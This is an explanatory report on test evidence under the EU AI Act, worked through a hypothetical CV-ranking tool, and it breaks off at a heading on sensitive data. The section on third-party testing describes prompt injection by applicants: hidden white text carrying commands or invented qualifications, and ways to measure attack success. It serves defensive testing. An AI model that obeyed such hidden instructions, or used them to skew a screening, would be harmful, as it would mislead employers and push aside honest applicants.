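# Test Evidence for High-Risk AI Systems and Systemic-Risk Models under the EU AI Act

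## What the Act regulates in each tier, and since when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. Most AI systems carry few or no duties under it, but two tiers of duties require companies to support their compliance with test results. The first tier covers high-risk AI systems, which are sold for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Companies that sell them must show that the system is accurate and robust and that they have examined it for bias. The second tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short, which are the most capable models and the kind behind the leading chatbots. Companies that develop them must evaluate and attack-test them for large-scale harm. The European Parliament's *AI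 Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### Systems and models

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the current text, gives the definitions in Article 3. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. ChatGPT, the product people use, is an AI system, and the GPT model inside it is a general-purpose model. One such model may be part of thousands of systems,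 but some systems contain none, such as a small classifier that a hospital trains to read one type of scan.

The distinction determines what a test result can show. The Act ties every system to an intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the task and the people concerned. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the rules for it depend on what the model can do.

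A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. Most testing duties in both tiers fall on providers.

In both tiers, the Act also defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It gives no formula for combining them, and the probability is easier to estimate for some systems than for others. The provider of a tool that screens thousands of job applications can use the tool's records to estimate how often it rejects a qualified person. No comparable count exists for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. A test can show whether the model can give useful help, but any estimate of the probability of an attack depends largely on argument.

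### How a system becomes high-risk

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body.

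In July 2026 the legislators narrowed this route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines a safety component as a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify, unless its failure would put health and safety at risk. The regulation also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which lists products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

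The second route into the high-risk tier is a list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, includes exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk uses. The legislators judged the uses themselves to be risky enough, so a system that a provider intends for one of them is high-risk by default, even if nobody has shown that the particular product is dangerous.

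There is a way out. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's text ties this to four cases:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
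- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for an exception. The provider itself assesses whether any other system qualifies. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

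Article 3 defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and threats to fundamental rights.

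Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, however, a model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which providers and authorities are to evaluate with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

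The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps such as multiplications). The total includes computation for pre-training, generating synthetic training data, fine-tuning and any other work before deployment meant to raise the model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, and only a handful of companies did it.

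A recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Developers can calculate it before running any evaluations, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a model below the threshold today may outperform one that was above it two years ago. Article 51 therefore provides for the European Commission to amend the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks. Crossing the threshold determines which developers must find out how dangerous their models are, but does not itself show how dangerous a model is.

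The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider may later submit a reasoned request for reassessment.

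### One CV-screening tool, two tiers

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that compares CVs with a job description, scores every applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked shortlist. The tool uses a language model that the firm rents access to from a large developer, which used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The firm added its own instructions, a scoring scheme and an interface, and it sells the result under its own name.

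The ranking tool is a high-risk system. Point 4 of Annex III, which Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* quotes, covers systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". By contrast, the law firm says everyday assistants that help personnel staff draft job adverts and annual reviews are generally not high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes almost exactly this ranking tool. Recruiters in its example can override the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could push down candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. A tool that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt. Scoring applicants on their likely suitability will usually also count as profiling, which would rule out any exemption.

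These examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6. The guidelines are not legally binding, as PLMJ's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out, but they indicate how the Commission reads the law. The law leaves little room for a different reading in the case of a tool that ranks people.

The underlying model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, so both tiers apply to what a recruiter sees as one piece of software, and each places duties on a different company. The developer must assess whether its model could contribute to large-scale harm, but does not have to show that the model ranks accountants well. The software firm must show that its tool works accurately and robustly on job applications and must examine it for bias, but has no duty to find out whether the model can explain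 how to culture a pathogen. The employer is a deployer, with different duties. The tiers are less separate than this example suggests, since threats to fundamental rights are on the Commission's list of large-scale harms, and one model could introduce the same bias into hundreds of hiring tools.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for the developer, and a national market surveillance authority is responsible for the software firm. If the developer, or another company in its group, sold the CV tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool too. The European Union's 2026 regulation makes exceptions to that rule, for example for critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products and the administration of justice, but not for recruitment. The AI Office also supervises any system that forms part of a very large online platform,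 whoever supplied the model.

### Two origins

The tiers differ so much because they have different origins. The high-risk tier comes from EU product-safety law and uses its terms, such as conformity assessment, notified bodies (the outside organisations that officials designate to carry out such assessments), CE marking and market surveillance. That law assumes a finished product with a known use, which a manufacturer checks against requirements before sale. The Commission's 2021 proposal followed this pattern. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament briefing. European Sources Online dates the Council's position to December 2022, the Parliament's to June 2023 and the compromise to December 2023. A general-purpose model fits the product pattern badly because its developer cannot list the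 uses in advance, and the legislators wrote separate duties for it.

### Dates

The rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect first, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models, according to the compliance site compliancehub.wiki.

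High-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. Under the original timetable, the CV tool's provider would have needed its evidence by 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, on 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force and moved the deadlines:

- Stand-alone systems under Annex III, including the CV tool, must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- Systems in products under Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

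In the preamble, the legislators explain that the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply were late, as were the alternative specifications and guidance, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the assessment framework. They thought that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament confirms the delay in the standards, reporting that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The later date also means that applicants must wait longer for the Act's protection. Data-protection and discrimination law still protect them, but until December 2027 the provider of a ranking tool does not have to give any authority the test evidence that the Act prescribes.

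A system whose first unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that replaces the language model in its CV tool every few months may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

| | High-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier |
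|---|---|---|
| Object tested | An AI system, in its intended purpose | A general-purpose model, for what it can do across uses |
| Harm in view | Harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of people the system affects | Large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber attacks or loss of control |
| Addressee | Provider of the system (the software firm) | Provider of the model (the developer) |
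| Supervisor | Usually a national authority; the AI Office if model and system come from the same company or group, with exceptions, or if the system is part of a very large online platform | AI Office |

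## Measuring the accuracy and robustness of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system works well enough for its intended purpose, and the Act leaves the provider to decide most of what "well enough" means. Article 15, in Osborne Clarke's edition of the current text, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle. It sets no metric or threshold, and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the results in the instructions for use.

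In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The paper divides the provider's work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each of these technical choices includes a judgement about acceptable errors, so a provider cannot treat it as a detail for the engineers to settle.

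### Fixing the purpose

The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool first has to describe the tool's purpose in enough detail to test the tool against it. "Ranks job applicants" is too vague. The firm has to specify the occupations, languages, countries and file formats, and whether recruiters will read the whole ranking or only the top of it. Sales material counts as part of the description, so if the firm promises good results for any job in any language in a brochure, it has to test a much wider range of uses.

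Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers 94 checklist items and 488 questions for recruitment tools built on another company's language model. Researchers in Pisa wrote them with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In one example, an employer uses a tool designed for engineers to screen executives. The provider can advise against this in its instructions, but if it can foresee that employers will do it anyway, it still has to estimate how badly the tool would perform.

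### Choosing and balancing the metrics

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy gives every case equal weight, so the score depends mostly on the common cases. It also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

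Other metrics separate the two errors. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real positives that the system finds. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct. For the CV tool, a positive is a suitable applicant, and the tool passes an applicant by scoring them above a cut-off. Low sensitivity mainly hurts applicants, who lose the chance of a job without a recruiter reading their application. Low precision mainly wastes the employer's time, though on a shortlist of fixed length every unsuitable applicant also takes a place from someone else. Since the high-risk tier exists to protect the people a system affects, wrongly rejecting an applicant deserves more weight than wasting a recruiter's time.

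A provider that tracks several metrics must either combine them or set a threshold for each. The F-score combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a parameter, beta, that adjusts their relative weight. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so it is a natural measure for a ranking. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a combined score makes it harder to identify the judgement behind it. The effect of beta is not linear, so an auditor who sees only the F-score would struggle to work out how much the developer cared about each kind of error. Reporting the metrics separately avoids this, but the developer still decides which error matters more by setting a stricter threshold for one than for the other.

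The Act's documentation rules, in Annex IV, require the provider to justify its metrics as appropriate for the particular system, but do not describe what a good justification looks like. For the CV tool, a good justification would at least have to name the harm each error could cause and explain why the chosen metric would reveal it.

### Setting thresholds before the test

Article 9 refers to "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The 2022 draft had "preliminarily defined", and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) presumed that the drafters chose the word because best practices did not exist yet and metrics might have to change. The final wording instead suggests that the provider sets the metrics and thresholds before running the test. A probabilistic threshold for the CV tool could be that it passes at least 75% of suitable applicants. According to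 the 2022 paper, the provider may also hire someone else to run the tests, as long as the provider remains responsible for the requirements.

An obvious benchmark is the person who does the job now, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that this still leaves the provider with choices to make. People differ in skill, so the provider must choose between the average and the best. If it uses several metrics, it must decide whether the system has to beat the human on all of them. The required performance also depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may be good enough at a lower level of performance. The CV firm could ask experienced recruiters to screen the test applications without seeing the tool's scores, and measure their errors in the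 same way as the tool's. If the recruiters find 70% of the suitable applicants, the firm can argue for a threshold of 75% for the tool.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating compliance checks, turns "appropriate" into a formula for robustness. The required pass rate is the larger of two numbers:

- a floor for the field, taken from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard
- the robustness level that the provider claims in its technical documentation, minus the largest loss it declares tolerable

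If the firm claims 90%, tolerates a loss of 5 points and works in a field with a floor of 80%, the system has to reach 85%. The formula lets an auditor see and check the firm's judgement. But a provider can reduce the required score by claiming less, though not below the floor. The floor therefore provides most of the protection, and no standard yet sets one for CV screening.

The lack of a minimum has drawn criticism since before the Act passed. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) objected that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but defined no testable level of quality. It compared the testing of AI systems to drug trials, and asked for a definition of the data the application will encounter, a minimum performance based on risk, and tests on independent random samples. The final Act partly covers the data and the sampling in Article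 10, but leaves the minimum to the provider. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues answer that uniform thresholds cannot work across uses as different as those on the Act's list. This is a good argument against one number for all high-risk systems, but a weaker one against a minimum for a single use such as CV screening, where the task and the harms are much the same from one product to the next.

### Building the test set

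Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. If developing the system doesn't involve training a model, these rules apply only to the test data. The CV firm rents its model, so the data questions that Punzi and colleagues wrote for this situation are about which file formats and languages the test data covers, where it came from, and how the firm chose the labels.

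The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, and distinguishes it from validation data, which developers use to tune the system. A firm that adjusts its prompts and cut-off score until they work well on a set of CVs has used that set for validation, so its results on those CVs will overstate the tool's accuracy. To test the tool, it needs a second set that it has not used for tuning. If the tool uses another company's language model, public CV collections may also inflate the results, because the model's developer may have included them in the training data.

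Labels are harder for recruitment than for melanoma, where a laboratory can examine the tissue. The firm has three main ways to decide who counts as suitable:

- Past hiring decisions are cheap to collect, but a test against them measures agreement with earlier recruiters, including their mistakes.
- Job performance is closer to what employers want to know, but it exists only for the people they hired.
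- A panel of experts can judge every applicant, at a cost, and the firm can measure how often the panellists disagree.

Article 10 requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. The definition of "suitable" is probably the largest assumption in the test.

The sample should then resemble the applications that employers will receive. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe stratified sampling, in which developers keep the proportions of chosen properties, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in each part of the data. Doing this for many properties at once requires a very large dataset, and a developer who balances each property separately may still have too few people with a particular combination of them. This shortage matters most for results by group, which need a separate test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also note that when several images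 come from one patient, splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of performance on new patients. Likewise, if one person applied for six jobs, all six applications should go in the same part of the data.

### Running the test on 2,000 applications

Suppose the firm collects 2,000 applications, of which a panel judges 400 suitable. The tool passes 320 of the suitable applicants and 160 of the unsuitable ones. The left-hand column below shows the result. The right-hand column shows what the result would be, at the same error rates, for an employer who attracts so many more unsuitable applicants that only 5% are suitable.

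| | 20% suitable | 5% suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, passed | 320 | 80 |
| Suitable, rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, passed | 160 | 190 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 1,440 | 1,710 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 80% | 95% |

The tool is right about 1,760 of the 2,000 people in the original test, an accuracy of 88%. That is only eight percentage points better than a program that rejected everyone, which would score 80%. The tool rejects one in five suitable applicants, and one in three of the applicants it passes is unsuitable.

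For the second employer, accuracy rises slightly, but the tool becomes much less useful because seven in ten of the people it passes are unsuitable. It still wrongly passes 10% of unsuitable applicants, but there are more of them. A program that rejected everyone would be more accurate by over five percentage points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants, is 85% for both employers, so it does not reflect the sharp drop in precision. An employer can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure in the instructions unless the firm also states what share of the test applicants were suitable.

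The figures are also estimates from a sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the most common way to measure this uncertainty. The tester draws many new test sets from the existing one and looks at how much the score varies. Here the sensitivity is based on only 400 suitable applicants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. The interval for precision runs from about 62% to 71%. If the firm had set a sensitivity threshold of 75%, the whole interval would lie above it. If the threshold were 80%, the measured figure would just meet it, but the true rate could easily be lower. The firm should therefore decide in advance whether the measured figure or the lower end of the interval has to meet the threshold. Halving the width of the sensitivity interval would take four times as many suitable applicants, or 1,600. The real intervals are probably wider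 than these, because applications for the same vacancy resemble one another and so carry less information than independent ones.

A comparison with a rival version shows why the Act requires metrics to be set in advance. Suppose a stricter version B of the tool passes 280 suitable applicants and 60 unsuitable ones. Its accuracy is 91%, its precision 82% and its sensitivity 70%. Version B scores higher than the original on accuracy and on the ordinary F-score (0.76 against 0.73). But if the firm sets beta to 2, which gives sensitivity more weight, the original scores higher (0.77 against 0.72). The choice is clearer when the harms are counted directly. The original wrongly rejects 40 fewer people and wrongly passes 100 more, so it is the better tool if one wrongful rejection is worse than two and a half wrongful passes. A firm that had not chosen its metric beforehand could run both versions,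 pick the one it preferred for other reasons, and then find a respectable metric to support that choice.

### Two requirements under the name of robustness

Good results on clean test data do not show how a system behaves when something goes wrong. Article 15 covers this in two paragraphs that commentators often merge. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, in particular those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) assigns unintentional causes to paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks to paragraph 5.

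The confusion over "robustness" comes largely from computer science, where the term covers both adversarial and non-adversarial conditions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests, drift detection and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, under a single requirement of technical robustness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert the safeguards, but notes in a footnote that the passage covers only adversarial robustness.

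Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while paragraph 5 requires it only to be resilient to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The tests differ more than the legal standards do. Faults occur more or less at random, so a tester can sample them and report an average. An attacker looks for one weakness that works and uses it repeatedly, and other people copy it. A tool that handles 99% of random typing errors correctly may therefore fail every time an applicant uses a particular trick.

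### Testing for faults and inconsistencies

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act's robustness provisions set general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness. It gives an overview for neural networks and defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could demonstrate. The paper replaces the general idea of robustness with two questions, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. The provider must name the aspect of performance that should stay stable and the disturbances it should withstand. The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

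The CV tool shows why the first question needs an answer. Suppose the firm converts its 2,000 test applications into scanned images, a format some applicants use, and runs the tool again. The number of suitable applicants it passes falls from 320 to 284, and the number of unsuitable ones falls from 160 to 116. Accuracy rises from 88% to 88.4%. A firm that had defined robustness as stable accuracy would report a success, although sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 71% and the tool rejects 36 more suitable applicants. Running the same applications in both formats also lets the firm count how many individual decisions changed. That number may be far larger than the change in the totals if some applicants gain and others lose.

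For the second question, the firm needs a list of disturbances, which could include two-column layouts, spelling mistakes, CVs in mixed languages, missing dates and very long documents. Other disturbances on the list come from the rented model. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the provider has tested for failures in third-party systems that its own system depends on, such as model updates, outages and changes in output behaviour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately break parts of a running system to see whether the rest can handle the failure. The firm might cut the connection to the model halfway through a batch of applications. If the tool then gives the remaining applicants a score of zero instead of an error message, the firm has found a fault that no accuracy test would reveal. Article 15 mentions backups and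 fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and here a fail-safe would stop the ranking and alert the recruiter.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the firm can score each application several times and record how often the applicant crosses the cut-off. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells employers about candidates whose scores show no statistically significant difference. If repeated runs rank an applicant anywhere from 40th to 70th, the tool should not present 52nd as a reliable rank.

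Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set principles and terminology, and standards for each field would list likely disturbances, their causes and suitable tests. The European standards bodies would maintain a repository of best practices and benchmarks, where providers could propose new methods and share experience. The field-specific lists would help most, since every CV-screening firm now has to identify disturbances such as scanned documents and two-column layouts for itself. The repository's weakness is that providers know the most about how their systems fail but have little reason to publish it, and some reason to recommend tests that their own products pass. Their proposal would limit this risk by treating providers' contributions as informative until an official update.

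### Two published tests from medical imaging

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of AI that detects disease in images, a use that can make a system high-risk as a medical device. Both studies measured AUROC before and after a disturbance, but they tested for different things.

One study tested a neural network that detects renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, in images of stained tissue. The researchers trained it on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. They then altered the images with six attack methods, each at three strengths, for a total of 18 conditions. The attacks were either white-box, where the attacker can see inside the model, or black-box, where the attacker sees only its answers. The researchers measured AUROC and the attack success rate, and examined 450 small sections of the images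 to see how severe the misclassification was. As defences, they tried training the network on attacked images and a modified form of training called dual batch normalisation.

The other study, on tuberculosis, trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. It tested the network on held-back X-rays from the same hospital, and then on an American collection. The disturbance was the change to patients from another country, not an attack.

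Under the Act, the kidney-cancer study would mainly support a claim under paragraph 5 and the tuberculosis study a claim under paragraph 4. Neither could replace the other, because a network might resist all 18 attack conditions and still fail on American patients. In the tuberculosis study, a drop in AUROC could come from the different patients or from the different definition of a positive case, because the Chinese set contains confirmed cases of the disease, whereas the American set contains features associated with tuberculosis along with other lung abnormalities.

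AUROC is also limited in both designs because it measures only whether the system ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off would start to miss cases. A provider whose system gives yes-or-no answers should therefore also report sensitivity and precision at the cut-off its customers will use.

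### Testing against third parties

The most likely attacker of a CV tool is an applicant. A candidate can put white text on a white background, which the language model reads but a recruiter does not see. The hidden text may be an instruction, such as a command to give the candidate the top rating, or false information, such as ten years of experience with a programming language. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined hidden text from real applicants and found that they overwhelmingly prefer false information to instructions. The paper suggests that this is because invented qualifications influence the score whatever the design of the screening system, while an instruction works only if the system has a particular weakness. A test that consists only of commands to ignore previous instructions would therefore miss most of the attacks applicants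 use.

It is debatable whether paragraph 5 covers hidden qualifications. An applicant is allowed to submit a CV, and a lie in visible text is ordinary dishonesty that a recruiter can question. But hidden text exploits the difference between what the tool reads and what the recruiter sees, and the applicant has no authority to alter the tool's output that way. It is safer for a provider to assume that the paragraph applies.

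The firm also has to define a successful attack. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), an attack study of CV screening, counts any improvement in the model's assessment of the candidate. *ResumeShield* (2026), an open benchmark with nine ways of concealing text, counts an attack only if the screening outcome changes. The stricter definition is closer to the harm in a system with a cut-off, because an applicant whose score rises but stays below the cut-off takes nobody else's place. In a ranking, however, even a small gain may move the attacker past an honest competitor. *ResumeShield* also cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were of similar quality and few cheated. The test should therefore specify how many applicants cheat at once.

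In a simple test of the CV tool, the firm could add hidden text to the CVs of 200 unsuitable applicants whom the tool rejected, and count how many now pass. It should also run the 200 unaltered CVs a second time, because some scores will drift above the cut-off by chance. If 30 pass with hidden text and 4 pass without it, the attack accounts for about 26 cases, or 13%. Testers should then try several techniques on each CV, as a determined applicant would. *ResumeShield* includes an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attack to the defences. The success rate of such an attacker is better evidence than an average over fixed techniques.

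Paragraph 5 also names data poisoning, which means manipulating the training data, and model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components. The CV firm can do little to test for either, because it sees neither the training data nor the model's internals. It can verify which version of the model it receives and check for unexplained changes in the scores. The developer runs attack tests too, but uses them to look for large-scale harm.

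### Declaring the figures

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe the test data and the system's performance for specific groups. A recital that Punzi and colleagues quote urges providers to make this information easy to understand and free of misleading statements.

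For the CV tool, "88% accurate" would satisfy the letter of Article 15(3) and mislead almost every reader. A more useful entry would contain the following:

- The firm tested the tool on 2,000 applications, 20% of them suitable in the judgement of an expert panel, for the listed occupations and languages.
- The tool passed 80% of suitable applicants (95% interval 76% to 84%), and 67% of those it passed were suitable (62% to 71%).
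- Where only 5% of applicants are suitable, expect about 30% of those passed to be suitable.
- With scanned CVs, the tool passed 71% of suitable applicants.
- Hidden text moved about 13% of the rejected applicants in the attack test above the cut-off.

For the last item, the firm can publish the rate without describing the technique, which cheats could copy. Employers need the rate to decide how carefully to check the CVs at the top of the list.

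These figures apply only to the version of the tool that was tested. Article 13 lets the provider list changes it had planned by the first conformity assessment, and their effect on performance. A new release of the rented model is harder to plan for because its developer decides when to release it and what to change. Punzi and colleagues give replacing the underlying model as an example of a change that may count as a substantial modification, and ask which bias, robustness and accuracy tests the system must then pass again. If a firm keeps its 2,000 applications private and does not tune the tool on them, it can rerun the test on every new version before customers receive it.

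## Testing a high-risk system for bias

A tool can meet its accuracy threshold and still reject suitable people from one group far more often than suitable people from another. The Act addresses this mainly through duties about data. Article 10 (Osborne Clarke's edition) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom deployers will use the system.

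These duties do not tell the provider what to measure. The Act does not define bias, so *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) borrows a definition that the Commission used in 2021. Under that definition, bias means consistent errors by a computer system that lead to unfair results, such as an advantage for one arbitrary group. The Act also names no fairness metric and sets no permitted gap between groups. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026), this leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law.

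### From data to outcomes

Meding argues that, read strictly, the examination in Article 10 covers only the data that goes into a system, not the decisions that come out. The result is odd for the CV firm, whose only data under Article 10 is its test set of 2,000 applications. The tool never learns from this data, so a bias in it would distort the firm's measurements without changing how the tool treats anyone.

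Other provisions do concern outcomes. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Article 15 regulates biased outputs directly, but only in systems that keep learning after release and could be fed their own past decisions as new data.

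Meding doubts that the general transparency rule in Article 13 requires fairness metrics. Even so, a firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would struggle to explain why its documentation contained no results by group.

### Examining the test data

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) is named after three common data problems, all of which could affect the CV test. The paper reports two open questions about the Act: which data biases lead to discriminatory models, and what evidence shows that a provider has done enough to find and correct them.

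Suppose 1,500 of the applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B, which could be men and women applying for technical jobs. The firm should check that these proportions resemble those among its customers' applicants, and that the smaller group is large enough to give a usable result. These aims can conflict, because a sample with realistic proportions may contain too few people from a minority. Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet its requirements, so the firm can keep its realistic sample and add a separate set of applications from group B.

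Label bias is harder to detect. If the expert panel underrates people in group B, it will label some suitable applicants "unsuitable", and the test will count the tool's rejection of them as correct. The firm can reduce this risk by removing names and other signs of group membership before the panel reads the applications. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether the provider designed its labelling process to include a variety of perspectives.

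A proxy is a feature that indirectly reveals group membership. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a CV tool that Amazon was developing in 2017. The tool penalised wording that indicated an applicant's gender, such as a reference to membership of a women's chess team. It was not necessarily less accurate for women. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical roles, and the tool learned from those decisions. Removing the gender field would not have helped, because other wording still indicated gender.

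To look for proxies, the CV firm can copy several hundred applications, change only the first name or the name of a club, and count how many decisions change in each direction. It should also run unaltered copies, as in the hidden-text test. Punzi and colleagues list similar evidence, including simulated applicant profiles and ablation tests, which remove one attribute from a CV and measure the effect on the score. If the decisions stay the same after a change, the tool does not react to that signal, but the two groups may still fare differently because of something the firm did not alter, such as career breaks or foreign degrees. The firm needs results for real applicants by group to find such differences.

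### When the firm may use sensitive data

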